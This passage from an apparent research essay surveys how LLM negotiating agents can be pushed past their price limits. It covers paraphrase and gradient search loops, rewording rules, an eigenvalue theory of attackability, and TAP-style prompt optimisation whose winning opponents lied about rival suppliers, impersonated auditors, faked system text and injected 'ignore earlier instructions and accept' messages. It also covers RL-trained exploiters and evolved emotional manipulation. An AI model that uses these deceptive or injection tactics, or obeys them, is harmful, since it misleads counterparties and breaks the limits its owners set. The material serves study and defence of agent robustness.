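| GPT-4o-mini | 0.36 | 1.79 |
| DeepSeek-V3 | 0.53 | 0.87 |
| DeepSeek-R1 | 1.69 | 0.50 |
| GPT-4.1 | 2.18 | 0.71 |
| o3 | 2.73 | 0.46 |
| o4-mini | 2.98 | 0.31 |
| Qwen2.5-14B | 4.78 | 2.14 |
| GPT-3.5 | 6.25 | 5.75 |
| Qwen2.5-7B | 11.76 | 7.91 |

These averages include budgets that were easy to respect. No buyer overspent when its budget was the retail price or 20% above it, probably because sellers seldom ask for more than retail. If the violations all fell in the other three budgets, the rates there were about five-thirds of the averages, or roughly 20% for Qwen2.5-7B, 10% for GPT-3.5 and 5% for o4-mini. The lowest budget was 80% of the wholesale price, so any deal had to break at least one side's limit. The correct outcome was no sale, but Qwen2.5-7B sold below wholesale in almost 18.5% of those negotiations.

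A model that reliably keeps to one limit may not keep to another. GPT-4o-mini had the best record as a buyer but sold below wholesale more often than five of the other models. o4-mini had the best record as a seller but went over budget almost ten times as often.

The smallest rates come from only a few deals. Each model was the buyer in about 2,250 negotiations, so GPT-4o-mini's 0.36% is about eight deals. GPT-4o read the messages to decide whether the two sides had agreed and at what price. A few misreadings could explain part of a rate that low, but they are unlikely to explain Qwen2.5-7B's rate. All nine models are also well behind the ones that companies now use as agents, so the figures are better evidence that written limits can fail without an attack than of how often they fail today.

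### What an average can hide

An average shift near zero is reassuring about ordinary messages, but a search looks for the rare message that changes the decision. Suppose there are 1,000 paraphrases of the $38 offer, and the agent always refuses 999 of them but accepts the other one 90% of the time. Average acceptance is then 0.09%, so the limit appears to hold. A tester who tries 50 paraphrases at random has only a 5% chance of including the one the agent accepts. A buyer who finds it can use it in every later conversation with a fresh copy of the agent.

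The average does limit how common such wordings can be. If mean acceptance over a set of wordings is a, then at most a share a/t of them can be accepted with probability t or more, because a larger share would push the mean above a. A mean of 0.1% therefore allows up to one wording in 900 to succeed 90% of the time, though it doesn't show that any such wording exists.

Averages across models can also mislead. When Zhu, Shah and Parkes asked bidders to consider the worst case for each possible bid, the average error fell only from $3.24 to $3.07, but Claude and Gemma improved while Gemini and GPT-4o got worse. An opponent who knows which model it faces can use that model's result instead of the average.

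In another test, they restated the payment rule to make it easier to understand. They told each bidder that it faced a "price to win" equal to the highest bid from anyone else, and that it would pay this price if it bid more. The payoffs were the same as under the original rule. The restatement had no detectable average effect on the four older models, and GPT-5 and GPT-5 mini were unaffected. Claude Sonnet 5, which is much newer than those four models, had bid exactly its value under the original description, but its bids were off by $8.70 on average under the restated one. In many of its written plans, the model correctly derived the best bid for a different auction, in which winners pay their own bids. With three bidders, that bid is two-thirds of the value. The average value was $24.50, so following this formula means bidding about $8.17 too low, close to the measured error. Zhu, Shah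 and Parkes found this failure without searching for one.

The eight bad deals in the consumer-market experiment's 2,250 negotiations could be chance failures that were equally likely in every conversation, in which case an opponent gains only by trying again. They could also come from a few seller messages that would work again on most fresh copies of the buyer. The violation rate is the same in both cases. A tester can tell them apart by replaying each conversation that ended badly, stopping just before the buyer's last reply, and counting how often a fresh copy agrees to the same deal.

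## Searching over paraphrases step by step

If an agent accepts only one of 1,000 wordings of a $38 offer, a buyer who tries them in random order needs about 500 queries on average to find it. The buyer can find it sooner if the responses to the first few wordings help to choose the next.

### The loop

Most published searches are versions of the same loop:

1. Generate new wordings from those kept so far, starting with the plain offer.
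2. Discard every wording that fails the equivalence check.
3. Send the rest to the target, at a cost of one query each.
4. Stop if the target accepts one. Otherwise, keep the wordings that got the most promising responses.
5. Go back to step 1, unless the query budget has run out.

The check comes before the query because it runs on the buyer's own computer and uses up no queries.

Greedy search keeps a single wording in step 4. Beam search keeps several, in case one that looks worse now leads to a better one later. *Token-Modification Adversarial Attacks for Natural Language Processing* (2021) describes genetic algorithms, which keep a population of texts and also combine them, for example by taking each word at random from one of two parent texts. Researchers have applied the same loop to refusals of harmful requests, where the candidates are rewordings of the request and the search stops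 when the model complies.

### What each response tells the searcher

The feedback limits how well step 4 works. Suppose the agent accepts one wording 2% of the time and another 4% of the time. A buyer who can read these probabilities can see that the second is better after querying each wording once. If the buyer sees only acceptances and refusals, those two queries will probably both return refusals, and an 80% chance of detecting the difference at the usual 5% significance level would take more than 1,000 queries with each wording. Until the agent accepts something, the buyer has almost no way to tell which wording is better, unless a counter-offer shows that one came closer than another.

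A buyer with the target model's weights can also compute a gradient, which estimates how the output would respond to a small change in the input. The model represents each word as a list of numbers. Replacing a word represented by e with one represented by e′ changes the buyer's objective L by roughly (e′ − e) · ∇L, where ∇L is the gradient. An offer of 12 words and a vocabulary of 30,000 allow about 360,000 single-word replacements. The buyer can rank them all with one gradient calculation, whereas a buyer who sees only probabilities needs a query for each. The ranking is approximate because swapping a word is not a small change, so the buyer still has to test the top few.

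The advantage of gradients over random search can be modest. Arockiaraj, Feng and colleagues (2026), in *Universal Adversarial Triggers*, reproduced a 2019 method that uses gradients to find three-word phrases that change a classifier's verdict when placed before any film review. Without an added phrase, the classifier labelled 91% of positive reviews correctly. The best phrase found with gradients cut this to 9%, while the best of many random phrases cut it to 11%. The gap was wider for negative reviews, where accuracy fell to 9% with gradients and 20% with random phrases.

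These phrases all changed the meaning of the reviews because they consisted of strongly negative or positive words. Arockiaraj and colleagues then added a beam search and a penalty for phrases to which a language model assigns low probability. The new phrases were grammatical and cut accuracy on positive reviews to as little as 4%. They are harder to spot, but adding a fluent insult to the start of a review still changes the review's meaning.

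Better feedback also can't make up for a poor supply of candidates. According to the survey by Madsen and colleagues, the 2018 attack HotFlip requires the target's gradients, while the paraphrase search by Ribeiro and colleagues only requires running the target. Yet Ribeiro and colleagues report that in sentiment analysis, HotFlip's meaning-preserving word swaps succeeded on about 1.6% of inputs, compared with about 33% for their own method when people picked from its top candidates. The two attacks had different targets, so the comparison is rough.

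### Paraphrases from translation, and the rules behind them

Ribeiro and colleagues tried their back-translated paraphrases from most to least similar to the original until the target changed its answer or the similarity score fell below their cut-off. Their method follows the loop but omits the selection in step 4, so a failed paraphrase doesn't influence the next one.

The study compared the program with crowdworkers on 100 questions about pictures and 100 sentences from film reviews. Three people worked on each item. Each person had ten attempts and saw immediately whether the target's answer had changed. A separate group judged whether the best attempt still meant the same as the original. By that standard, people succeeded on 34% of the picture questions and the program on 36%. When people instead chose from the program's five best candidates, the rate rose to 45%. For the film reviews,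 the three rates were 25%, 26% and 33%.

People and the program often succeeded on different items. On the picture questions, the program changed about 6 characters on average, while people changed about 18, often by restructuring the sentence or mentioning something visible in the picture. At least one of the two succeeded in 52% of cases, so a buyer who combines wordings from several sources can expect to find more that work.

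Ribeiro and colleagues also derived their replacement rules because a rewording that flips the answer to one question may not apply to the next. Suppose the target answers "Which color is it?" differently from "What color is it?" The program extracts the smallest change, from "What" to "Which". It also generates rules that include the neighbouring word or its part of speech, such as "What" plus a noun to "Which" plus the same noun. It then discards any rule that breaks equivalence in more than 10% of the sentences it applies to. The rule that only changes "What" to "Which" fails this test because it produces questions such as "Which is he doing?" From the remaining rules, the program builds a small set that flips many different answers, adding at each step the rule that contributes most.

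The noun rule turned 3.9% of the target's correct answers about pictures into wrong ones, and changing "color" to "colour" did so for 2.2%. These figures can make a rule look weaker than it is. Nie (2019), in *Semantically Equivalent Adversarial Rules for Debugging NLP Models (ACL 2018)*, a blog post about the paper, points out that perhaps only 2.2% of the questions contain the word "color", in which case the rule would succeed every time it applied.

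Writing such rules by hand is difficult. Ribeiro and colleagues asked 26 people with graduate training in the field to write some and showed them how many answers each rule flipped. Each person chose at most ten rules, and these flipped 3.0% of correct answers about pictures and 3.3% of those about reviews. The same people then reviewed the program's rules and kept those that preserved meaning, which flipped 14.2% and 10.9%. For the picture questions, reviewing took 10 minutes on average and writing took 17.

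### Why a rule is worth more than a single flip

A rule for rewording offers spreads the queries used in the search over many deals. Suppose a buyer needs 200 queries to find a wording that works on one seller's agent. The buyer could instead use 2,000 queries to find a rule that works on 5% of offers. Applying the rule to 1,000 offers takes another 1,000 queries and yields 50 acceptances, or one for every 60 queries in total. Each seller sees only one message, so a cap on repeated offers does not protect them.

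The buyer can find the rule on one model and use it on another. Singh, Joshi and colleagues (2020), in *Model Robustness with Text Classification*, used gradients to find replacement rules for one classifier of product reviews, then applied them to two others without using information from inside them. Changing one word lowered accuracy by about 3 percentage points on the first classifier and one of the others, but by only 1 point on DistilBERT, the most accurate of the three. Changing three words lowered it by 4 to 5 points on all three.

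Not all of these rules preserved meaning. One replaced "first" with "second", which may not affect whether a review is positive but would matter in an offer to pay by instalments. A buyer who takes rules from another task has to check again that they don't change prices or conditions.

Ribeiro and colleagues also used the accepted rules to repair the target models. They applied the rules to the training data and retrained the models, which reduced the error rate on inputs altered by these rules from 12.6% to 1.4% for pictures and from 12.6% to 3.4% for reviews, without significantly changing accuracy on ordinary inputs. The altered test inputs came from the same rules as the new training data, so the results are not evidence that the retrained models would resist other rewordings.

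### Replacing words with synonyms

Many attacks from the same period used a simpler generator, which replaces one word at a time with a synonym. For an offer of 12 words with five possible synonyms each, greedy search tries all 60 replacements, keeps the best, and then tries the 55 replacements for the remaining 11 words. Making three changes this way takes 60 + 55 + 50 = 165 queries. Another method needs only 27. It first deletes each word in turn to see how much the target's probabilities depend on it, which takes 12 queries, and then tries the five synonyms for each of the three most important words, which takes 15 more.

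*Searching for a Search Method* (2020) compared such methods on text classifiers. Ranking the words first worked best when few queries were allowed, while greedy and beam search did better with more. The genetic algorithm did worse.

In one set of tests, keeping eight candidate texts at each step instead of four raised the success rate only from 42.0% to 42.7%, while almost doubling the number of queries, from 2,857 to 5,546. The source of synonyms mattered much more, with success in the same tests ranging from 42% to 95% across three sources when four candidates were kept. Some of that range may come from looser synonyms, since Morris and colleagues found that most successes of one such attack disappeared under a stricter check of meaning.

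These searches work poorly for a buyer who sees only acceptances and refusals. Deleting a word from the $38 offer will usually produce another refusal, which doesn't show whether the word mattered. A buyer could run the search on a copy of the seller's model and send only the best results, but those might not work on an agent with different instructions.

### Rewriting by a language model

A fixed list of synonyms doesn't account for the surrounding sentence. CLARE, a 2021 method that Arockiaraj and colleagues summarise, blanks out part of a sentence and uses a language model to fill the gap. It can replace a word, insert one or merge two into one. Current language models can rewrite an entire offer, including its order and tone.

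In *Explanation-Guided Metamorphic Testing of Specialized Language Models*, Chen and Besenk (2026) studied whether a rewriter does better when an explanation method chooses the word to change. Their targets were four small classifiers of film reviews, news stories and software issue reports. The explanation method scores each word by its influence on the target's answer. A language model then removes or weakens the highest-scoring word, or inserts a distracting one. Two automatic checks discard rewrites that change the meaning too much or read much less naturally than the original.

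The rewordings are only meant to preserve the correct label, which is a looser requirement than preserving meaning. For example, changing "superb" acting to "good" acting makes a review less enthusiastic but keeps it positive. An equally loose rule for offers could allow "I'll pay $38 today" to become "I'll pay $38 soon".

Chen and Besenk got the best results with occlusion, an explanation method that masks one word and measures how much the target's confidence drops. It is nearly the same as the word ranking in the synonym attacks. It requires the target's probabilities but no gradients, so an opponent without the weights could use it whenever the target outputs its confidence.

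On average, 3.70% of the guided rewrites were verified flips, meaning that they changed the target's answer and passed both checks, compared with 1.61% across three kinds of simple edit, such as deleting a word. Most of the gain came from the language model rather than the explanations. When it weakened or removed the word chosen by occlusion, 4.63% of rewrites were verified flips, but 3.91% still were when the word was chosen at random. With inserted words, guidance made no significant difference.

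The checks changed the results more than the guidance did. Deleting the highest-scoring word from film reviews flipped one classifier's answer 17.6% of the time, but only 1.7% of deletions both flipped the answer and passed the checks. Human reviewers of a sample agreed that 95% of the rewrites that passed the meaning check had kept the correct label. They also approved about three in five of the rewrites that the check rejected, which suggests it was strict.

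A language-model rewrite took 4.7 seconds to generate and check, compared with 0.2 seconds for a simple edit. The delay matters to a tester with thousands of inputs but makes little difference to a buyer who can send only a few dozen messages.

The flips also showed what the classifiers relied on. Removing the word "bug" from an issue report could change its category even when the rest of the text clearly described an error, and removing a news agency's initials from a headline about European stocks changed the story's category. A searcher who notices such a pattern can turn it into a rule.

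### A local theory of attackability

A search identifies the inputs whose decisions it managed to flip, but it doesn't measure how vulnerable the others are. *Generalised Eigenvalue Geometry of Semantic Adversarial Attacks* (Anthony and Salehzadeh Nobari, 2026) proposes a way to estimate this with two models. The target model converts a text into a list of numbers, called its representation, and bases its decision on that. A reference model makes its own representation of the text, and a rewording counts as equivalent if it moves this reference representation by no more than a budget η. The searcher tries to move the target's representation as far as possible within that budget.

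Anthony and Salehzadeh Nobari treat small rewordings as if they were continuous. Let the vector u record how far a text has moved in each of several directions, such as formality. For small changes, the squared movement is approximately uᵀAu in the target and uᵀBu in the reference model, where the matrices A and B describe how sensitive each model is to each direction. The searcher's problem is to

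maximise uᵀAu subject to uᵀBu ≤ η².

The largest possible value is η²λ\*, where

λ\* = max (uᵀAu / uᵀBu) over all u ≠ 0.

This λ\* is the top generalised eigenvalue of A and B, the largest λ for which Au = λBu has a nonzero solution u. That u is the searcher's best direction, the one in which the target moves most for a given movement in the reference model.

Suppose rewordings of the $38 offer differ only in formality and word order. One unit of formality moves both representations by 2. One unit of word order moves the target's by 1 and the reference model's by 0.5. If the two effects are independent, squaring these numbers gives

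A = diag(4, 1) and B = diag(4, 0.25).

The ratio is 4/4 = 1 for formality and 1/0.25 = 4 for word order, so λ\* is 4. With a budget of η = 0.2, the searcher can change formality by 0.1, which moves the target by 0.2, or change word order by 0.4, which moves the target by 0.4. Word order is the better choice, even though a one-unit change in formality moves the target more.

A large movement does not change the decision if it goes in the wrong direction. Suppose the target computes a score by multiplying the numbers in its representation by weights w and adding a constant, and refuses the offer if the score is positive. The weights are scaled so that their squares add up to 1. Let γ be the distance between the offer's score and zero, and let J be the matrix that converts u into movement of the target's representation, so that A = JᵀJ. Within this approximation, a flip is possible exactly when

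η√Σ > γ, where Σ = wᵀJB⁻¹Jᵀw.

In the example, J = diag(2, 1). If w = (0.8, 0.6), then Σ = 0.8² × 1 + 0.6² × 4 = 2.08, and the searcher can move the score by 0.2 × √2.08, or about 0.29. This can flip an offer with γ = 0.25 but not one with γ = 0.35, even though the representation as a whole can move by 0.4. The best rewording changes formality by 0.06 and word order by 0.33.

Σ is never larger than λ\*, so the target is safe within this approximation whenever η√λ\* ≤ γ. Anthony and Salehzadeh Nobari found this guarantee too conservative to be useful for FinBERT, a small model that classifies sentiment in financial news. λ\* was typically about 30 times as large as Σ in one version of the calculation and about 110 times as large in the other.

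The ratio γ/√Σ, the smallest budget at which the approximation allows a flip, was more useful for ranking sentences. Given one sentence that real paraphrases could flip within a typical budget and one that they couldn't, it identified which was which 91% of the time. But it always underestimated the budget needed for a real flip.

The approximation also assumes that the searcher can try every direction, while a real search has a finite list of candidates. With four paraphrases per sentence, the search reached FinBERT's decision boundary for about 11% of sentences. This rose to 31% with 25 paraphrases and 39% with the full lists of up to 40, while the approximation predicted 97%. Part of this gap arises because the approximation tends to predict too many flips, and part because the paraphrases barely varied in the direction that mattered. One successful paraphrase therefore proves that the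 target is vulnerable, but the target may still be vulnerable after a failed search, because a paraphrase that wasn't tried could succeed.

The number of candidates needed to cover all directions grows exponentially with the number of directions. At a spacing of one-tenth of the budget, ten directions would take roughly ten billion candidates. A searcher who already knows the best direction needs only about ten steps along it, and a gradient helps find that direction.

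This theory fits real words and negotiations less well. No word lies halfway between "refund" and "rebate", so there may be no actual sentence in the best direction. The theory also describes a single text and a simple score, while a selling agent writes its reply token by token and bases it on the whole conversation so far. If the reference model is weak and barely distinguishes $38 from $48, uᵀBu is close to zero for that change and λ\* can become very large. The agent would then appear highly vulnerable, when the supposed rewording had actually raised the price above the limit.

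## An opponent optimised for profit

The buyer of the desk only wants to pay less, and does not need to keep the offer's meaning or even its terms fixed. In March 2026, Wang and colleagues published an experiment that also had no equivalence rule. They rewrote an opponent's instructions, let the opponent bargain with a target, and kept the instructions that earned the most money.

### Searching over instructions

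The opponent is also a language model. Its prompt describes the game, gives the opponent's reservation price and instructs it to maximise its payoff. The search changes only this prompt. Wang and colleagues adapted the search from Tree of Attacks with Pruning (TAP), a method for finding prompts that get models to comply with harmful requests. They score each attempt by the opponent's surplus, whereas TAP uses another language model to assign the score.

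The search repeats four steps for five rounds:

1. Write three variants of every prompt in the current pool.
2. Have the opponent play several games against the target with each variant.
3. Score each variant by the opponent's average surplus.
4. Keep the four best variants as the next pool.

The best variant from the last round becomes the attacker. A full pool produces twelve variants per round, so one search tests at most 60.

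For the desk, one variant might tell the buyer's agent to open at $15, and another might tell it to mention a rival seller. The agent still writes its own messages and reacts to the replies, so the search finds a way of bargaining rather than a particular sentence. The feedback is also more informative than a yes or no, because the buyer's surplus rises with every dollar the seller concedes.

Wang and colleagues used GPT-5.2 as the opponent throughout. The six targets were GPT-5.2 itself and five models that anyone can download. Each game lasted at most ten turns, counting both sides. After each search, the researchers played 20 new games with the winning prompt and 20 with the original one. The new games matter because a variant may win a round partly by luck.

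A strong opponent has an advantage even without a search. *Scaling Laws for Strategic Interactions*, by Zhang, Chen and colleagues, reports more than 5,000 games with over 30 models, in which stronger agents extracted more from weaker ones. The opponent's strength can't explain the gains here, because the original prompt also ran on GPT-5.2.

### Four games and their results

In this version of the ultimatum game, both players can propose splits of the 100 points. Each has a reservation price of 30, so a player's surplus is its points minus 30, or zero without a deal. In the sale, the opponent is a buyer who values the good at 80, and the target is a seller whose cost is 40. In the shared project, each player gains 70 if their hidden contributions add up to at least 100, and both get their money back otherwise. In the auction, two bidders each value the item at 30 and submit one sealed bid.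 The higher bidder wins and pays its own bid. Neither player sees the other's reservation price or value in any of the games.

The table gives the opponent's average surplus with the original prompt and with the optimised one.

| Target | Ultimatum game | Sale | Shared project | Auction |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| GPT-OSS-120B | 20.50 → 65.00 | 29.10 → 60.26 | 14.50 → 70.00 | 12.20 → 29.15 |
| Qwen3-32B | 21.00 → 64.45 | 25.65 → 48.75 | 21.00 → 45.50 | 14.49 → 20.49 |
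| MiniMax-M2.5 | 21.50 → 57.85 | 24.55 → 48.50 | 17.25 → 39.00 | 6.80 → 24.05 |
| GLM-4.6 | 22.00 → 55.25 | 24.80 → 45.25 | 16.00 → 37.75 | 9.15 → 27.60 |
| Kimi-K2 | 21.25 → 42.40 | 19.68 → 40.50 | 19.75 → 30.00 | 4.45 → 27.35 |
| GPT-5.2 | 20.25 → 39.10 | 17.85 → 36.75 | 16.50 → 31.30 | 7.62 → 16.80 |

The opponent earned more after the search in all 24 cases, and each increase was statistically significant at the 5% level. Wang and colleagues print a 95% confidence interval beside each increase, but the intervals appear to be for the opponent's surplus after the search, since all 24 are centred on it. For GPT-OSS-120B in the ultimatum game, for example, the increase is 44.50 but the interval runs from 65.0 to 65.0.

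### Deals worse than no deal

Every accepted split in the ultimatum game leaves the two players with a combined surplus of 100 − 30 − 30 = 40. With the original prompt, the opponent got about half of this from every target. If the opponent gets more than 40, the target ends up below zero, although it could have had zero by refusing. Against GPT-OSS-120B, the opponent averaged 65, so the target averaged 40 − 65 = −25. The interval has no width because all 20 games ended with the same split, 95 points to 5.

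For the first five targets in the table, the two players' average surpluses add up to exactly 40, so those targets accepted a deal in every game. Against GPT-5.2, the opponent averaged 39.10 and the target −13.10, which add up to only 26. Since a refusal contributes zero, GPT-5.2 must have accepted in 26/40 of the games, or 13 out of 20. The printed margin of 13.82 supports this, because thirteen deals at about 60 and seven refusals would give a margin of about 13.8 either side of the opponent's average.

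When GPT-5.2 accepted, the opponent's average surplus was 39.10/0.65 ≈ 60, which corresponds to a split of about 90 points to 10. GPT-5.2 was taking about 10 points when its reservation price was 30. Kimi-K2 never refused, but it got almost 28 points on average and lost only 2.40 per game. So the opponent earned less from GPT-5.2 than from Kimi-K2, even though GPT-5.2 lost far more. An owner who cares about losses would rank these two targets in the wrong order by looking only at the opponent's profit.

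The sale is closest to the desk example. The buyer's surplus is 80 minus the price, so a surplus above 40 means that the seller sold below its cost of 40. The intervals are narrow enough to rule out any failures among the 20 negotiations with each target, so the average price is 80 minus the average surplus. GPT-OSS-120B sold for an average of 19.74, about half its cost. Qwen3-32B, MiniMax-M2.5 and GLM-4.6 averaged between 31 and 35. Kimi-K2's average of 39.50 was also below cost, but the difference was small enough to be due to chance. Only GPT-5.2 averaged above its cost, at 43.25, compared with 62.15 under the original prompt.

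In the shared project, GPT-OSS-120B paid the full 100 in every game for a benefit of 70, while the opponent paid nothing. Qwen3-32B also lost money on average. MiniMax-M2.5 contributed at least 69 on average and kept a surplus of at most 1. The remaining averages don't rule out losses, since a project that falls short gives both players zero and lowers the average.

A bidder that loses an auction pays nothing, so when the targets lost, they earned zero and missed a profit they could have made. Against GPT-OSS-120B, the opponent paid less than 1 on average when it won. GPT-OSS-120B could usually have won and earned 28 by bidding 2.

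These results come from one optimised prompt for each target and game. A second search might have found a better or worse prompt, so small differences between targets mean little. The comparison with the original prompt also doesn't show how much of the gain required a search. The original prompt didn't suggest lying, and one handwritten instruction to impersonate an official might have achieved some of the same results. The targets' own prompts were minimal too, and Wang and colleagues later stopped most of the attacks with rules drawn from the attack records.

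### Which tactics survived selection

Wang and colleagues grouped the opponents' messages by similarity and had a language model label the groups. They list 21 groups across the four games. Some contain ordinary bargaining, such as proposing an even split or answering a concession with a smaller one.

Many groups rely on anchoring, in which the opponent opens with an extreme offer or presents only a few splits, all bad for the target. Cosentino, Shekkizhar and colleagues (2026), in *Counterparty Modeling is Not Strategy*, found that opening offers heavily determined the final agreements between model negotiators, even when the agents had correctly inferred what the other side wanted. Anchoring counts as context wrapping because an earlier offer doesn't change what the final one is worth.

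Urgency also leaves the terms unchanged. In the sale, the buyer claimed to have a cheaper supplier whose offer would soon expire. The buyer had no such supplier in the game, so this was also a deception. But even a true claim would not have justified the sale, because a seller whose cost is 40 does better losing the customer than selling for 20.

When the opponent used false authority, it posed as an auditor, a compliance officer or the supervisor of a test, and claimed that further haggling would bring a penalty. The actual payoffs stayed the same, but a target that believed the message could reasonably accept the offer to avoid the penalty. This is deception, and the offer as described is not payoff-equivalent to the plain offer.

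False claims about the rules change the described payoffs even more directly. One opponent told its target that the display had swapped the two players' shares, and that a split shown as 95 to 5 in the opponent's favour actually favoured the target. In the auction, another claimed that each unit of the bid stood for ten dollars. The target could have checked such claims against the real rules in its own prompt, but it trusted the opponent instead.

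Other messages imitated system commands and told the target to ignore its earlier instructions and accept, which security researchers call prompt injection. These messages neither describe the offer nor give a reason to take it, so they aren't rewordings under any of the equivalence rules.

Wang and colleagues write that the opponent did not rely primarily on injection or similar attacks. However, their descriptions of at least 11 of the 21 groups mention a false authority, fake system text or injected instructions. They don't report how much money each tactic earned. The experiment therefore shows that an opponent optimised for profit can push these targets past their reservation prices, but not how far it could get by rewording an honest offer.

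### Private reservation prices and announced limits

The experiment also differs from the desk sale because none of the targets had announced a limit. Each had a reservation price and instructions to maximise its payoff, but had to infer that a deal below that price was worse than none. An instruction never to accept less than 30 might have held better, as might an earlier refusal in the conversation, since it would have been part of the model's input when it answered. But announcing a limit gives the opponent a number to aim at. In one group of messages, the buyer kept asking the seller for its lowest price.

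*Used Car Salesbots?* (Miceli-Barone, Belle and Cohen, 2026) provides some evidence on what happens when the other side knows the limit. In its experiments, copies of the same model bargained with each other over groceries. The models tested were two Claude models, GPT-5.2, GPT-5.5 and the small Qwen3.5-9B. In one condition, each side knew only a range for the other's reservation price. In another, the seller knew the buyer's exact reservation price, while the buyer still knew only a range.

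The buyer did better when the seller knew its reservation price, although game theory predicts that the seller should gain from knowing it. The buyer's average share of the surplus rose from 53% to 70% with Claude Sonnet 4.6, from 44% to 59% with GPT-5.5, and also increased with the other three models. Sellers gained in the same way when the buyer knew their reservation price. Miceli-Barone and colleagues suggest that the informed side gave way to the other's ambitious opening offers. Against an ordinary opponent, then, a known limit did no harm. But the researchers had supplied the true figure, so the opponents had no reason to suspect a bluff, as they might if the other side announced its own limit.

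The result changed when the opponent was trained for profit. Miceli-Barone and colleagues trained Qwen3-8B as a seller using reinforcement learning, which adjusts a model's weights to make rewarded behaviour more likely. The reward was the seller's share of the surplus, or zero if there was no deal. The buyer was a copy of the same model without this training, and the seller knew the buyer's exact reservation price.

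With one of the two training methods, the average sale price was above the buyer's reservation price by 2.5% of the available surplus. If a bag of rice was worth $1.60 to the seller and $2.60 to the buyer, the average price would be about $2.63. In this game, both sides name a price at the same time, and if the buyer's price is at least as high as the seller's, the sale takes place halfway between the two. A sale above $2.60 therefore requires the buyer to bid more than the rice is worth to it.

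This seller's deal rate fell by 28 percentage points after training. With the other method, the price rose by less, but the deal rate fell by only 13 points and the seller's average profit rose by 31% of the surplus, compared with 18%. Pushing some buyers past their limits was therefore not the most profitable strategy here, because too many others walked away.

The trained model's messages were as bland as before. In one example from Miceli-Barone and colleagues, a model trained in both roles kept talking about a fair price while asking for more than the buyer's reservation price. Prompt search led GPT-5.2 to tell elaborate lies, while training led a much smaller model to make extreme offers in plain wording. A defence that looks only for suspicious language would miss an opponent like the trained model. However, the untrained buyer was weak, since it had 8 billion parameters and its ability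 to reason before answering was switched off.

An opponent can be smaller than the model it exploits. In *Learning Robust Social Strategies*, a 2025 study of agents in social dilemmas, a 7-billion-parameter model trained against a frozen GPT-OSS-120B did poorly at first but began to exploit it after about 50 training steps. The same approach worked against GPT-5 nano. It failed against an agent whose policy resembled tit for tat, which rewards cooperation and punishes exploitation, because the most profitable strategy against that agent was to cooperate.

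### Evolved emotions

Wang and colleagues let the search change anything in the opponent's prompt, whereas *EvoEmo* (Long, Xu and colleagues, 2025) varies only the emotion that a buyer expresses. Before each turn, the software picks one of seven states, such as anger, sadness or neutral, and tells the buyer's model that it feels that way. The choice depends on a table of probabilities for moving from one emotion to the next. The search starts with many random tables, tries each in negotiations, favours those that score well, recombines their sequences of emotions and alters a few at random.

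The score for a completed deal is proportional to

b / (1 + log e), where b = (a − p) / (a − c).

Here a is the asking price, p the agreed price, c the seller's cost and e the number of rounds. A failed negotiation scores zero. Suppose the desk's owner, whose reservation price is $35, asks $60. A deal at $45 gives b = 15/25 = 0.6, and if it takes ten rounds, the score is about 0.18 with natural logarithms. A deal at about $47.30 after six rounds scores the same, so the buyer's policy gives up a little money for speed.

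Long and colleagues tested every pairing of GPT-5 mini, Gemini 2.5 Pro and DeepSeek-V3.1 as buyer and seller on 20 items priced from $50 to $5,000. In all nine pairings, the evolved buyer saved more than a buyer given no instructions about emotion or one told to use a single fixed emotion. In a separate test, the average saving rose from 11.4% of the asking price after one iteration of the search to 35.4% after three and 41.7% after five, but five more iterations did not increase it further.

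The most effective emotion depended on the seller. GPT-5 mini conceded more to anger and disgust, and DeepSeek-V3.1 to sadness and fear. Gemini 2.5 Pro barely responded to any fixed emotion, but the evolved policies still lowered its prices. The search and the test used the same sellers, so the savings may be smaller against other models.

These results are better evidence about haggling than about limits. Long and colleagues count an agreement as a deal only if the price is at least the seller's cost, so their measure can't detect a sale below cost. As with the copy of GPT-4 that begged, some of the gain may also come from different offers rather than the emotion.

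They also describe sellers that invented deadlines and made false claims about an item's condition, and attribute this to the optimisation. But only the buyers' policies evolved, and the sellers had no emotional instructions, so the optimisation probably didn't cause the sellers' behaviour.

### Training a model to get the reply it wants

In *The Stackelberg Speaker*, Zhang, Ye and colleagues (2025) trained a model to make other players' messages more persuasive in games such as Werewolf, where players with hidden roles try to talk each other into voting a particular way. The name comes from Stackelberg competition, an economic model in which one player moves first and takes the other's likely response into account.

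One language model drafts a message and lists three replies it would like from the next player and three it would not. A smaller model then writes eight versions of the message. A third model stands in for the next player and supplies the probability of each reply. The reward for a version m is

R(m) = Σ log P(desired reply | m) − Σ log P(undesired reply | m).

Training makes versions with above-average rewards more likely. In the desk example, the desired reply might be an acceptance at $38 and the undesired one a statement that $40 is the lowest price. Suppose a version raises the probability of the acceptance from 0.1% to 1% without changing the probability of the undesired reply. Its reward rises by ln 10, or about 2.3, even though 99% of replies would still be something else. The buyer can use the stand-in's probabilities in place of those a real seller would hide, as long as the two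 respond to wording in roughly the same way.

The training used 4,000 turns from each game and took about 50 hours on four graphics processors. Zhang and colleagues then had the trained model rewrite the messages of existing game-playing agents. Over 500 matches of Werewolf, the win rate of the best existing agent rose from 38.6% to 44.7%. In Avalon, a similar game, it rose from 57.4% to 61.3%. The rewriting also helped when GPT-5 wrote the drafts, although none of the training data came from that model.

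The gains were smaller in Sotopia, a set of simulated social situations that includes negotiations. A language-model judge scored how well agents achieved their goals from 0 to 10. The best agent's average rose from 8.70 to 8.92 overall and from 7.16 to 7.59 on the hardest tasks. Training for persuasion therefore carried over modestly to a setting with some bargaining.

Zhang and colleagues didn't require the rewritten message to keep the draft's meaning, and it tended to be longer. The games also have no reservation price, and a player who changes a vote after a persuasive message may be right to do so. The method is the useful part for the buyer, because a trained rewriter, like a replacement rule, can be reused with many sellers.

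### Exploitability against equilibrium

Wang and colleagues measured each opponent against the same opponent before the search. Game theory offers a benchmark that doesn't depend on how good the original prompt was. In a Nash equilibrium, neither player can gain by changing only its own strategy. The exploitability of a target's policy f is the most that an opponent can earn against it, minus what the opponent would earn in equilibrium:

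E(f) = max s(φ, f) − s\*, over all opponent policies φ.

Here s is the opponent's average surplus and s\* is its equilibrium surplus. A search can give only a lower bound on E, because it may miss a better opponent.

In the ultimatum game, the target can always get zero by refusing, so no equilibrium gives the opponent more than the whole surplus of 40. GPT-OSS-120B's exploitability is therefore at least 65 − 40 = 25, and Kimi-K2's is at least 2.4. The calculation gives no positive bound for GPT-5.2, because the opponent earned only 39.10. GPT-5.2 still lost 13.10 per game compared with refusing every offer. Its seven refusals lowered the opponent's profit by destroying some of the surplus, but they didn't make up for its losses on the 13 bad deals.

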